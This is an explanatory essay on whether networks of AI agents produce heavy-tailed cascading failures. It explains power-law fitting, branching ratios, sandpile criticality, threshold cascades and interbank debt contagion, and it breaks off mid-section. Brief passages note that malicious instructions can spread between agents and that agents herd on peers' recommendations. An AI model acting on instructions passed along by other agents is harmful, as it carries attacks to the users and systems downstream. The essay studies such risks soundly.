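# Do networks of interacting AI agents produce heavy-tailed cascading failures?

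## What a heavy-tailed cascade is and how to test for one

A cascading failure is a sequence of failures in which earlier ones cause later ones. In a blackout, for example, a transmission line trips and its load shifts to neighbouring lines, some of which overload and trip too, until a whole region loses power. Most cascades stop early, but in power grids the few that don't account for much of the total damage. Physicists and engineers have studied this pattern for decades in power grids, banking systems and toy models of sandpiles. It might also appear in the networks that software developers are now building from AI agents that hand work to one another.

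An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) that carries out tasks by taking actions such as calling software tools or messaging other agents. An agent network is a set of AI agents in which some agents' outputs become other agents' inputs. Suppose a retailer runs three agents. A research agent looks up last year's demand for a product and reports 12,000 units when the true figure was 1,200. A planning agent builds a stocking plan on that number, and a purchasing agent places the orders. The 
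planning and purchasing agents each did their jobs correctly, but on a bad input. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical agents, describes cascades as one agent's error becoming another's trusted input. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) points out that malicious instructions can spread through the same channels. Cascades can also happen without a false statement. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that agents recommending unfamiliar songs converged on songs that other agents had already recommended.

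The size of a cascade depends on the unit used to measure it. The retailer's cascade can be measured as three agents, perhaps forty orders, or the money in unsold stock. No cascade in that network can exceed three agents, but the financial loss has no obvious limit. Researchers also use units that don't measure failure. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, measure a cascade by the number of reasoning steps that descend from one starting claim, whether or not anything went wrong.

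Many components can also fail together without a cascade. If ten purchasing agents run on the same model, and that model misreads a date format, all ten may place bad orders on the same morning without exchanging a message. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one shared fault makes many components fail at the same time and the failure does not spread between them. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* warns that such failures defeat redundancy, so a classical reliability model may badly underestimate the risk. The US nuclear regulator (NRC) also includes in this category components with deficiencies that would have made them fail on demand, even if the demand never came.

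### The shape of the tail

With an exponential distribution, each extra unit of size multiplies the chance of getting that far by the same factor, so large events become negligible quickly. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. The best-known case is the power law, whose density falls as x to the power of minus α, where α is the exponent. Under a power law it is each *tenfold* increase in size that multiplies the chance of getting that far by a constant factor, namely 10 to the power of minus (α − 1). (Some authors quote the exponent of this tail probability, which is one lower than α. It is an easy way to misread a paper.)

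Two distributions related to the power law come up often. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. This distribution is heavy-tailed, but its tail eventually falls faster than any power law. A truncated power law is a power law multiplied by an exponential that makes sizes above a cutoff much rarer. Strictly, it is not heavy-tailed, because the exponential dominates at the largest sizes, but below the cutoff it behaves much like a heavy-tailed distribution.

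Two distributions with the same mean can give very different chances of a large event. A power law with exponent α = 2.2 and a minimum size of 1 has a mean of (α − 1)/(α − 2) = 1.2/0.2 = 6, and the chance that an event reaches size 100 is 100 to the power of −1.2, or about 1 in 250. For an exponential with the same minimum and mean, that chance is e to the power of −99/5, or about 2.5 in a billion. The table adds a log-normal with the power law's mean and median (unlike the others, it allows sizes below 1) and a version of the power law with its cutoff at 100.

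| Distribution | Mean | Median | Chance of reaching 100 | Chance of reaching 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 2.2 | 6 | 1.8 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Log-normal | 6 | 1.8 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 41,000 |
| Power law truncated at 100 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1 in 1,450 | 1 in 850 million |
| Exponential | 6 | 4.5 | 1 in 400 million | effectively never |

Under the power law, the 1 event in 250 that reaches size 100 or more causes about 40% of the total damage. The typical event is smaller than under the exponential, however, so an operator who saw only ordinary days would think the power-law system was safer. The log-normal is nearly indistinguishable from the power law at size 100 but differs from it tenfold at size 1,000, so anyone with data only up to 100 would struggle to tell which of the two applies.

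### Spread, tail shape and self-organization

Whether agent networks fail "like power grids" depends on three things: whether failures spread from one component to another, whether the sizes of the resulting cascades are heavy-tailed, and whether the system drives itself into the state that produces such cascades.

Self-organized criticality is the tendency of some slowly driven systems to move to a critical point without outside tuning. The physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced the idea in 1987. A critical point is the boundary between cascades that die out and cascades that can take over the system. Ordinarily somebody has to tune a system to reach it, as when a laboratory sets a temperature very precisely. If a system keeps returning to its critical point, the benefit of a one-off safety improvement may wear away.

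Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015), in *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, blame much of the field's confusion on people inferring that a system is critical and self-organized because it produces avalanches or because it shows a power law. To call a system self-organized critical, they require scaling that does not depend on a control parameter, power-law correlations in both space and time, and evidence that the system tunes itself.

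*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) models a power grid in a way that separates the three questions. One line fails, the flows redistribute according to the physics of electricity, overloaded lines trip, and the grid breaks into islands that have to shed demand. Failures clearly spread in this model. The number of customers who lost power had no heavy tail when the cities had similar populations, drawn from a uniform distribution, but it did when the populations followed a power law, and its exponent matched theirs. So spread alone does not produce a heavy tail, and the heavy tail here came from the city populations, without any self-organization in the model.

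A heavy tail does not imply that failures spread, either. In *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, Touboul and Destexhe (2015) simulated 2,000 units that fired at random and never affected one another. The units shared only a firing rate that drifted over time. Touboul and Destexhe then used a method that neuroscientists apply to recordings of brain cells. They cut time into short bins and called every unbroken run of non-empty bins an avalanche. The avalanche sizes followed a power law with exponent 1.47 and the durations one with exponent 1.9, close to the 1.5 and 2 that theory predicts for a critical system, and both power laws passed a statistical test. A log of agent failures could look the same if the agents shared an error rate that drifted with, say, the difficulty of the day's work, even if no agent misled another. The problem arises partly because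 the method groups events by time. Cascades that an analyst reconstructs from who used whose output are much less likely to be spurious in this way, though they need better records.

### The standard test

A power law gives a straight line on a histogram with logarithmic axes, and for a long time the usual way to find one was to look for that line and read off its slope. But other distributions also give roughly straight lines over the range that most data sets cover. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) plotted samples of 100 points each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential, and all three looked roughly straight.

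The fitted slope is unreliable even when the data do follow a power law. For 10,000 synthetic points with a true exponent of 2.5, fitting a line to the histogram gave 1.39 or 1.19, depending on the bin widths. The error bars were only 0.05 and 0.02, so nothing in the output would have warned a user that the estimates were wrong. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, by Goldstein, Morris and Yen, also finds line-fitting unreliable and also recommends maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable.

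The procedure that Clauset and his co-authors proposed instead is now standard. The analyst first chooses a lower cutoff, because real data rarely follow a power law all the way down. For each candidate cutoff m, the analyst fits a power law to the events of size m or more and measures the largest vertical gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). The analyst then picks the cutoff with the smallest gap. A cutoff that is too low biases the exponent by including events that don't belong to the tail, and one that is too high discards good data. In a deliberately hard trial, the method needed about 1,000 events above the cutoff to locate it accurately.

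Given m, the exponent follows from a short formula:

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / m)

Here n is the number of events above the cutoff, and the sum runs over their sizes xᵢ. The formula is for continuous sizes; whole-number counts need a slightly different one. The standard error is approximately (α − 1)/√n, so an estimate of 2.2 has a standard error of 0.12 with 100 events and 0.012 with 10,000. This error formula assumes that the events are independent. A thousand cascades from ten runs of one agent network, all using the same model on similar tasks, probably contain much less information than 1,000 independent events would.

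An analyst can fit a power law to any data set, so the next step is a goodness-of-fit test. The analyst generates artificial data sets from the fitted power law (about 2,500 for a p-value accurate to two decimal places), fits a new power law to each, and measures how far each set is from its own fit. The p-value is the fraction of artificial sets that are further from their fits than the real data are from theirs. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. A high p-value supports the power law, but only weakly. When they tested log-normal and exponential samples of 100 events or fewer, the samples passed as power laws on average because there was too little data to rule one out.

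The last step therefore compares the power law directly with the alternative distributions. For each pair, the analyst computes how probable the data are under each distribution, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and checks whether the result is further from zero than chance would explain. If it is not, the data cannot distinguish between the two. The truncated power law needs a modified version of this comparison because it includes the pure power law as a special case and therefore always fits at least as well.

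Of 24 data sets previously claimed to follow power laws, from earthquakes to book sales, 17 passed the goodness-of-fit test. Only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, was convincing against every rival distribution. The log-normal remained possible for all but one of the 24. A log-normal is also heavy-tailed, and for many purposes in studying agent networks, any heavy tail matters, whatever its form. The first comparison to look for is therefore with the exponential, which is not heavy-tailed. The choice between power law and log-normal becomes important when someone wants to extrapolate to failures larger than any yet seen, or to infer the mechanism from the tail's shape.

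### Pooled data and small systems

Combining several distributions can produce what looks like a heavy tail even if none of them has one. For example, an operator might log cascades from three kinds of job, each with exponentially distributed sizes. Routine jobs produce 90% of the cascades, with a mean size of 2, harder jobs produce 9%, with a mean of 20, and very hard jobs produce 1%, with a mean of 200. In the combined log, 64% of cascades exceed size 1, 7.0% exceed 10 and 0.67% exceed 100. Each tenfold increase in size cuts the number of cascades above that size roughly tenfold, as a power law with exponent 2 would. The pattern breaks only between sizes 100 and 1,000, where the number drops a hundredfold.

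Priesemann and Shriki (2018) showed mathematically in *Can a time varying external drive give rise to apparent criticality* that random events can produce approximate power laws without influencing each other, if their rate changes over time. Four equal periods with different constant rates were enough to give distributions much like those in brain recordings. Shuffling the events in time, which evens out the rate, made the distributions close to exponential again. A perfect power law cannot arise this way, because the weights it would require do not have a finite sum, but an approximate one can extend over a few orders of magnitude, and real data seldom cover more. They advise varying the width of the time bins, since the sizes of truly critical avalanches hardly change with bin width. They argue that ultimately only intervention can separate a system's internal dynamics from an outside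 influence. For an agent network, that could mean planting a known error and following it, or cutting the messages between agents to see whether the large failures persist.

Mixtures of real power laws cause a milder problem. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) argues informally that a blend of power laws with different exponents can look like a single power law, in which case the pooled exponent may not describe any of them. The remedy in both cases is to fit each task type and each topology (the pattern of who can pass information or load to whom) separately. *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) does this, running the statistics on each sample separately and pooling only to draw the figure.

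Small systems cause the opposite error, hiding a tail that a larger system would show. A cascade cannot involve more agents than the system has, and it starts to run out of agents that have not yet failed well before it reaches that limit. *Finite System-Size Effects in Self-Organized Criticality Systems* (2021) gives the usual description, a power law multiplied by an exponential factor that makes the distribution fall faster near a characteristic size. *Finite-size scaling and cutoff functions of critical avalanches under cubic saturation* (Kojima, Hosoda and colleagues, 2026) derives the whole crossover for one model at its critical point, from a power law at moderate sizes to an exponential at the largest. For the power-grid model, Nesti and colleagues estimated that about 10,000 nodes are enough to show the power law when the cities are fixed. Their simulation of the German grid, which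 had fewer than 600 nodes, did not recover it.

Short records have much the same effect as small systems. With an exponent of 2.2 and a minimum cascade size of 1, the largest of 200 cascades will typically be around size 80. Cascades larger than that cause 40% of the damage, but the record may well contain none of them.

Near the cutoff, a power law with the wrong exponent can also easily fit well. *Power laws in physics* (2022) gives the example of a simulated magnet in which the correct exponent emerged only when avalanche sizes spanned more than four factors of ten. Settling the form of the curve took a simulation of a billion units, and smaller runs gave a clean but false power law. In a network of 500 agents, cascade sizes counted in agents span fewer than three factors of ten.

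Repeating the measurement at several system sizes tests whether the size of the network sets the cutoff. If the cutoff moves outwards as the network grows, the limit came from network size rather than from how failures spread. Watkins and colleagues explain that the cutoff should move in a self-organized critical system, because only the system's size limits an avalanche there. But Touboul and Destexhe also saw the cutoff move outwards in a simulated network of connected neurons that was far from a critical point.

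## Branching, sandpiles and other models that produce heavy tails

The simplest model of a cascade is the branching process. One component fails and directly causes a random number of further failures. Each of these causes its own random number, independently of the others, and the cascade ends when nothing new fails. The average number of failures that one failure directly causes is the branching ratio, m. Francis Galton and Henry Watson studied the process in the 1870s to understand why prominent families died out, and scientists at Los Alamos later used it to work out how neutrons multiply in a chain reaction. *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (Corral and Font-Clos, 2012) derives the model's main properties using the example of an earthquake, treated as a chain of small patches of rock that slip and set one another off.

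### From the branching ratio to the size of a cascade

The first failure causes m others on average, those cause m², those cause m³, and so on. If m is below 1, the mean number of failures in a cascade is 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m).

Getting the whole distribution takes one more assumption. If each failure can hit a large number of other components, each with a small independent probability, then the number it directly causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean m. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, make this assumption for power grids. For a cascade to end at exactly s failures, those s failures must between them have caused s − 1 others (all but the first). The sum of s Poisson numbers with mean m is itself Poisson with mean ms, which gives the chance of that total. However, many sequences with the right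 total would have ended the cascade early. Of the s ways to rotate such a sequence, exactly one keeps the cascade going until the last failure, so the chance has to be divided by s. The result is the Borel distribution:

P(S = s) = e^(−ms) · (ms)^(s−1) / s!

The same argument explains the tail. At m = 1, s failures cause s others on average, so a total of s − 1 is close to the likeliest outcome and has a chance of about 1/√(2πs). Dividing by s gives a probability that falls as s^(−3/2), a power law with exponent 3/2. Below m = 1, the required total of s − 1 drifts further from the expected ms as s grows, and this adds an exponential factor. For large s,

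P(S = s) ≈ s^(−3/2) · e^(−s/s*) / (m√(2π)), with s* = 1/(m − 1 − ln m)

This is a truncated power law, and near m = 1 its cutoff s* is close to 2/(1 − m)².

| Branching ratio | Mean size | Median size | Cutoff s* | Chance of reaching 100 | Chance of reaching 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 57 billion | effectively never |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 190 | 1 in 57 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 20,000 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 60 |

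At m = 1, about 8% of cascades reach 100 failures and 2.5% reach 1,000. The mean is infinite, but the median is still 2. Raising m from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the mean number of failures by ten but does not change the size of a typical cascade.

The exponent of 3/2 does not depend on the Poisson assumption. Dobson and colleagues cite a 1949 theorem by Richard Otter that gives the same exponent at m = 1 under mild conditions, and Corral and Font-Clos explain that a finite variance in the number of direct failures is enough. A record can look critical even if m is not exactly 1. In *Topological properties of epidemic aftershock processes* (2019), a study of how earthquakes trigger aftershocks, the Borel distribution at a branching ratio of 0.99 was indistinguishable from a power law over the observed range.

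### Above the critical point

Let q be the chance that a cascade dies out by itself. It dies out only if every failure that the first one directly causes starts a chain that also dies out. If the number of these direct failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, then q = e^(−m(1−q)). When m is 1 or less, the only possible value is q = 1, so every cascade dies out. At m = 1.5 there is a second solution, q = 0.42, which is the correct one, so 58% of cascades don't die out by themselves.

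Cascades that take off would grow forever in an infinite system, but in a finite one they eventually stop because fewer components are left to fail. Suppose there are n components, each can fail only once, and each failure hits any given other component with probability m/n. If a fraction r of the system ends up failing, a component survives only if all rn failures miss it, which has probability about e^(−mr). So r = 1 − e^(−mr), which is the same equation as for the chance of taking off. At m = 1.5, it gives r = 0.58.

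A system of 10,000 components at m = 1.5 therefore has two kinds of cascade. In 42% of cases the cascade stays small, averaging 2.7 failures and almost never reaching 100. In the other 58%, about 5,800 components fail, give or take a few hundred. Almost no cascades have sizes in between. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes the same change in the shape of the distribution, which is a power law with an exponential cutoff when the branching ratio is at or below 1 and has two separate peaks when the ratio is above 1.

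How much of the system a runaway cascade reaches depends on what spreads. In the model that Dobson and colleagues approximate, each failure adds a fixed load to every other component, so the survivors get closer to failing as the cascade goes on. In their branching approximation with 1,000 components, the chance of losing all of them was 0.025 for a branching ratio of 1 and 0.797 for a ratio of 2. In an agent network, a false figure that agents copy from one another could leave some of them unaffected, but handing a crashed agent's work to the remaining agents could cause them all to fail.

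Heavy tails therefore appear when m is near 1, while a system with m well above 1 fails in an all-or-nothing way. How near m must be depends on the size of the system, because the cutoff exceeds the number of components n once m is within about √(2/n) of 1. That margin is 0.014 for 10,000 components, 0.06 for 500 and 0.2 for 50. A network of 50 agents would look critical at any m from roughly 0.8 upwards, although this would be hard to tell with so few possible cascade sizes. The change above m = 1 is also gradual. At m = 1.05, about 9% of cascades take off. In a system of 10,000 components, these average about 940 failures, but their sizes vary so much that no clear gap separates them from the smaller cascades.

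Developers would probably not leave an agent network at m = 1.5 for long, since more than half of all initial errors would wreck most of its work. A network with m slightly below 1 is harder to catch, because large failures are rare enough to miss in testing. But m is unlikely to be that close to 1 unless something pushes it there.

### The sandpile

Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), in *Self-Organized Criticality*, gave the standard example of a system that moves to its critical point on its own. Each square of a grid holds some grains of sand. A square that reaches four grains topples, sending one grain to each of its four neighbours, and grains that cross the edge are lost. Here is one avalanche on a 3 × 3 grid, started by a grain landing on a centre square that held three. All squares with four grains topple at the same time.

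| Step | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Grains lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain lands | 2 3 1 | 3 4 2 | 1 3 3 | – |
| 1 | 2 4 1 | 4 0 3 | 1 4 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 0 2 | 0 3 3 | 3 0 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 1 2 | 1 3 4 | 3 1 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 1 3 | 1 4 0 | 3 1 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 2 3 | 2 0 1 | 3 2 1 | 0 |

One grain caused eight topplings, and eight grains fell off the edge. If the next grain lands on the centre square, nothing topples, because it would take four new grains there to set off another toppling.

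The pile settles at an average height that nobody sets in advance. When it is low, avalanches stop before the edge and added grains accumulate, but when it is high, avalanches sweep across the grid and carry sand off it. Bak and his co-authors started their simulations with far too much sand, let the pile settle, and then disturbed single squares. On a 50 × 50 grid, the number of squares affected followed a power law with exponent 0.98 over a roughly hundredfold range. A three-dimensional version gave an exponent of 1.35. Both are below the branching process's 3/2, which assumes that a cascade never returns to a component it has already hit. On a small grid, cascades often do return, as the centre square shows.

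Corral and Font-Clos describe a version without a grid, set in a government office, whose link to branching is exact when the office is very large. Each clerk keeps at most one document. A clerk who receives a second passes two documents to randomly chosen colleagues. If a fraction p of the N desks already hold a document, each document passed on has a probability p of setting off another clerk, so each clerk sets off m = 2p others on average. The office receives a new document only when no documents are moving, and clerks occasionally throw one away. From one new document to the next, p changes by (1 − d)/N, where d is the number thrown away. It rises slightly after small avalanches and falls more sharply after large ones, and these changes balance at p = 1/2, where m = 1.

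### What self-organization requires

Dickman, Muñoz and colleagues, in *Paths to Self-Organized Criticality*, turn such examples into a recipe. The units stay inactive below some threshold and pass load to one another above it. The system must have a critical density of load, below which activity dies out and above which it continues indefinitely. Load enters in very small amounts while the system is quiet and leaks out slowly while it is active. The density can only settle at the critical value, because it rises whenever it is too low and falls whenever it is too high.

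In the usual sandpile simulations, the program waits for each avalanche to finish before it adds a grain. Dickman and colleagues doubt that a system supervised in this way should be called self-organized. Without the supervision, grains must arrive at some steady rate, and the pile is critical only in the limit where that rate goes to zero. The rate therefore still needs tuning, although a very slow rate is more likely to occur in nature than a branching ratio of exactly 1. The amount of sand added or lost at each step must also be small, because a pile that gained or lost a tenth of its sand at a time would keep jumping over the critical density without settling there.

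They also require the load to be something the units hold and pass on. The contact process, a simple epidemic model, has a critical infection rate, but the model's rules set that rate, and no unit holds it. An epidemic doesn't change the rate, so somebody would have to tune it by hand after every outbreak to keep it at the critical value.

### Other sources of heavy tails

Good design can also produce a power law. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, imagine a forest on a 32 × 32 grid in which a spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The owner wants to have as many trees as possible left after a fire. With random planting, the best density is near the critical point, because above it most trees belong to one connected cluster and a single spark can burn them all. An owner who leaves firebreaks can plant much more densely, and on this grid more than 90% of the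 squares still held trees after an average fire. But firebreaks take up space, so the best plan puts many where sparks are common and few where they are rare, which lets the rare sparks burn large blocks. The fire sizes had a power-law tail for many patterns of sparks, including bell curves, and over a range of densities, without the forest passing through a critical state.

Carlson and Doyle regard the power law as the least important feature of such systems. They consider it more important that the systems withstand the hazards their designers planned for but are extremely fragile to others. For example, a single tree in a firebreak lets the fire through. If the forest's owner planned for sparks that follow a bell curve and the sparks instead fall evenly, large fires become more common than small ones.

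Agent networks could easily end up like this. A developer might add validators only to the steps that failed in testing, and then a new model or a new type of customer could cause errors to start elsewhere. However, a single developer rarely controls the whole network. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) replaces the forest's one owner with many self-interested ones, which seems closer to a network whose agents belong to different companies. *Re-inventing Willis* raises a doubt about the theory itself, pointing out that in a generalized version of the model, Carlson and Doyle get a power law of failure sizes only by assuming other power laws, two of which are enough to produce it.

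Reinforcement can also produce heavy tails. If things attract attention in proportion to the attention they already have, their popularity grows exponentially. If it grows at rate g and their ages follow an exponential distribution with rate r, the chance that popularity exceeds x is x^(−r/g), a power law, even though nothing has failed or spread. Something similar may be happening among agents. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) examined 12 days of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that attention was extremely unequal and a hierarchy formed quickly. It suggests that language models may have learned to defer to popular accounts from their training text. According to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

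Unequal attention can lead to unequal failure sizes. If the size of a failure is the number of agents that rely on the one that broke, a heavy-tailed distribution of popularity gives a heavy-tailed distribution of failure sizes, even if each failure stops after one step. Nesti and colleagues make this kind of argument to link blackout sizes to city sizes. They add that the exponents for the two are remarkably similar in US records, and that both imply a finite mean, whereas a power law with exponent 3/2 would have an infinite one.

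Unequal influence can also give a branching process a heavy tail even when it is far from its critical point. In the aftershock model, large earthquakes trigger many more aftershocks than small ones, and cascade sizes had a power-law tail even at a branching ratio of 0.30. An agent network with a few very influential agents could therefore have a low average m and still produce very large cascades. Measuring m separately for the most widely read agents would reveal this.

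### Do agent networks load themselves?

The branching ratio m of an agent network depends on how many agents use each output, how often a wrong input makes an agent's own output wrong, and what share of errors the checks miss. Suppose three agents use each output, a wrong input makes an agent's output wrong 60% of the time, and checks miss half of the errors. Then m = 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the developer reduces checking so that 55% of errors are missed, m rises to 0.99. In a very large network, the mean cascade then grows from 10 failures to 100, while the median stays at 2. If the checks miss five errors in six, m is 1.5, and an error that gets past the first agent has a good chance of spreading through much of the system.

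Unchecked work is therefore a reasonable counterpart to sand, and several ordinary pressures would increase it. Checks cost money, whether a person or another model does them. Giving agents more autonomy tends to increase the number of other agents and tools that act on each output. After a few quiet months, a developer may be tempted to remove checks that seem to catch nothing, even though typical cascades look much the same at a branching ratio of 0.9 as at 0.99. A bad incident, however, gives developers a reason to add checks. Dobson and colleagues mention a similar argument that economic and social forces may drive power grids towards criticality.

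The separation of time scales looks plausible, since an error can pass between agents in seconds while developers change permissions and checks over weeks. But a busy network runs many tasks at once, so its cascades may overlap and merge, unlike sandpile avalanches.

It is more doubtful that agents have thresholds. A square of the sandpile can hold three grains without affecting its neighbours, but one false figure may be enough to mislead an agent. Workload fits the idea of a threshold better, since an agent with a growing queue or a crowded context window (the text the model can take into account at once) might cope well up to some point and then start to fail.

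The biggest difference from a sandpile is that agents copy errors when they pass them on. A toppling square loses the sand it gives away, whereas a research agent that sends a false figure to three colleagues still has it. In this respect an agent network is more like the contact process, in which the epidemic itself doesn't move the infection rate towards its critical value. If m does return to 1, it will be because people keep adjusting the checks, as the babysitter does in Dickman and colleagues' comparison.

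People may also adjust too crudely. After a serious incident, a company is likely to switch the network off or require human approval for everything, which might take m from 1.1 to 0.5 in an afternoon, and then relax the rules over the following months. A network managed like this could alternate between long quiet periods and near-total failures, without settling close enough to m = 1 to give a clean power law. Small networks don't have to be as close, because they look critical over a wider range of m. But developers replace the underlying models every few months, and each replacement may change m before any slow feedback can take effect.

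Feedback can also come from replacing agents. *Self-Organization to the Edge of Ergodicity Breaking in a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) analyses a model that repeatedly replaces the agent at one extreme of a population of simple learning agents. Each replacement can set off a cascade of behaviour changes in other agents, and the population settles where the cascade has a branching ratio of 1. The agents are equations rather than language models, but a developer who kept replacing the worst performer in a large network would be doing something similar. Dickman and colleagues also count picking out the most extreme unit as supervision, because it requires information about the whole system.

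Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, measured something close to load, though in single agents working through long tasks. When they raised the stress on an agent in a controlled puzzle, the amount of stress predicted almost perfectly which runs would collapse (0.979, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In a simulated retail service desk, stress that arose by itself early in the task predicted later failure only weakly (0.616). They conclude that the evidence does not support a sharply defined critical regime. Load can therefore matter a great deal when an experimenter imposes it, but this does not show that agents in ordinary use drift towards a tipping point. Reports of heavy-tailed cascades in agent networks, such as Venkatesh and Cui's, do not show it either, because several of the mechanisms above produce heavy tails without any feedback.

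A direct test would track m over time. A developer could plant known errors at regular intervals, count how many further errors each one directly causes, and record how much of the network's work goes unchecked. The developer would then make a deliberate improvement, such as adding a validator that cuts m from 0.95 to 0.7, and keep measuring. If m stays at 0.7, the network has no restoring feedback. If m rises again over the following months as the developer drops other checks and connects more agents, the improvement has increased output rather than safety.

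## Contagion models from interbank and other networks

The branching process assumes that each failure affects other components independently, so extra links can only raise the branching ratio. This assumption fits an agent that passes on whatever it receives. But a component with many inputs often depends less on each one, and then extra links can also stop a cascade. Researchers have studied this effect mostly in banks and infrastructure.

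### Accepting what others say

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, wanted one explanation for fads, new technologies that suddenly catch on, and large power failures. Each node in his network is either off or on. A single node starts on, and each other node switches on permanently once the fraction of its neighbours (the nodes it is linked to) that are on reaches a threshold φ.

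If one of a node's k neighbours is on, the node switches on only if φ is at most 1/k, the fraction of its neighbours that are on. Watts calls nodes that meet this condition vulnerable. With φ = 0.18, a node is vulnerable if it has five neighbours or fewer, because 1/5 is above 0.18 and 1/6 is below it. In a large, sparse network, a cascade has to begin among vulnerable nodes, because hardly any node has two neighbours on at the start.

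Whether the cascade can grow depends on how many new links each link leads to. Let p_k be the share of nodes with k neighbours and z the average number of neighbours. A link is more likely to lead to a well-connected node, so the node at its far end has k neighbours with probability k·p_k/z. If that node is vulnerable, it switches on and exposes the k − 1 nodes on its other links. Each link therefore leads on average to

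m = Σ k(k − 1) · ρ_k · p_k / z

further links, where ρ_k is the probability that a node with k neighbours is vulnerable. This is a branching ratio counted in links, and the cascade condition is that it exceeds 1.

More links give a cascade more routes but leave fewer nodes vulnerable. If links are placed at random and φ is 0.18, m is 0.98 when nodes average one neighbour, 1.94 when they average three and 0.91 when they average six. Large cascades are possible when the average is between about 1.02 and 5.8, which Watts calls the cascade window. Below that range the network is too fragmented for a cascade to travel far, and above it too many nodes cannot be tipped by a single neighbour.

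The two edges of the window produce very different cascades. In simulations with 1,000 nodes, cascade sizes at the lower edge, where nodes had an average of 1.05 neighbours, followed a power law with exponent 3/2, as in a critical branching process. At the upper edge, with an average of 6.14 neighbours, almost every cascade was tiny and the sizes fell off exponentially, but one cascade in 1,000 trials spread to the whole network. An analyst who saw only the other 999 trials would have concluded, even after proper testing, that the tail was thin.

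By the formula, m is only about 0.85 at 6.14 neighbours. The simulated window extends a little past the calculated one because the networks are finite. The formula counts only nodes that a single neighbour can switch. If a cascade grows fairly large, some nodes have two neighbours that have switched, and at φ = 0.18 two are enough to switch any node with up to 11 neighbours. From then on, each new failure makes the remaining nodes easier to switch. So a developer who planted single errors in an agent network could measure an m well below 1 even though the network can fail completely. Planting two or three errors among the inputs of the same agent would be a better test.

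When thresholds vary between nodes, the window widens, because some nodes switch easily yet have enough links to pass the change on. When the number of neighbours varies, random shocks become less dangerous, because the nodes that a single neighbour can switch are mostly poorly connected. But a shock that starts at a hub is more dangerous. Near the edges of the window, a node's chance of setting off a large cascade is roughly proportional to its number of neighbours.

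Among AI agents, this model is most like the case where an agent accepts a claim because enough of its peers make it. Watts suggests thinking of the neighbours as incoming signals. With a threshold of 0.18, a planning agent that reads four reports on last year's demand would adopt a false figure if it appeared in one of them, but an agent that reads eight would need to see it in two.

Extra reports only help, though, if they cover the same thing. If an agent gets demand from one colleague, prices from another and delivery dates from a third, each added input is another way for its plan to go wrong. Errors then spread more like a disease than a threshold cascade. For networks in which all nodes have about the same number of neighbours, k, the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives the condition for a large epidemic as an infection rate above 1/k, and for a large threshold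 cascade as a φ below 1/k. More links therefore make a large epidemic easier and a large threshold cascade harder. Before connecting more agents, a developer would need to know whether the new links repeat information the agents already get or add information they can't check against it.

Unlike a node in the model, an agent can also check a claim. If the planning agent can open the sales database, it may reject a figure that appears in all eight reports, or accept a correction that appears in only one. An agent can also reverse a decision later, whereas a node in the model stays on once it has switched on.

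Messages can also change as agents pass them on. One agent might round 12,000 units to "over 10,000" and another might drop a note that the figure was provisional. An agent that reads both versions could easily mistake them for independent sources that agree, and a single error would then push it over its threshold. Conflicting versions sometimes help, because they may prompt the reader to look up the original. The model includes neither effect because a node's state passes along a link unchanged.

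### Unpaid debts

Banks lend to one another, so a bank that cannot pay may leave its creditors unable to pay theirs. If the debts form a loop, the shortfall comes back to the first bank. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to settle all the debts at once. In the basic version, a bank pays in full if it can. Otherwise it hands over everything it has, and its creditors share this in proportion to what it owes them. So the total that bank i pays is

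pᵢ = min(dᵢ, eᵢ + payments received from other banks)

where dᵢ is its total debt and eᵢ is the value of its assets outside the system. The payments it receives depend on what the others can pay, which may depend on pᵢ. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and, under mild conditions, is unique.

Suppose banks A and B owe each other 60 and each also owe 60 to bank C, which has no debts. A and B each have outside assets worth 66. With the 60 it expects from the other, each has 126 to cover a debt of 120. Now A's outside assets fall to 30. If B paid in full, A would have 90 and could pay 45 to each creditor. But B would then have only 66 + 45 = 111, so it could not pay in full either, which leaves A with less, and so on. The payments settle with A paying 84 in total and B paying 108:

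| Bank | Outside assets | Received from A | Received from B | Debt | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | – | 54 | 120 | 84 |
| B | 66 | 42 | – | 120 | 108 |
| C | not needed | 42 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

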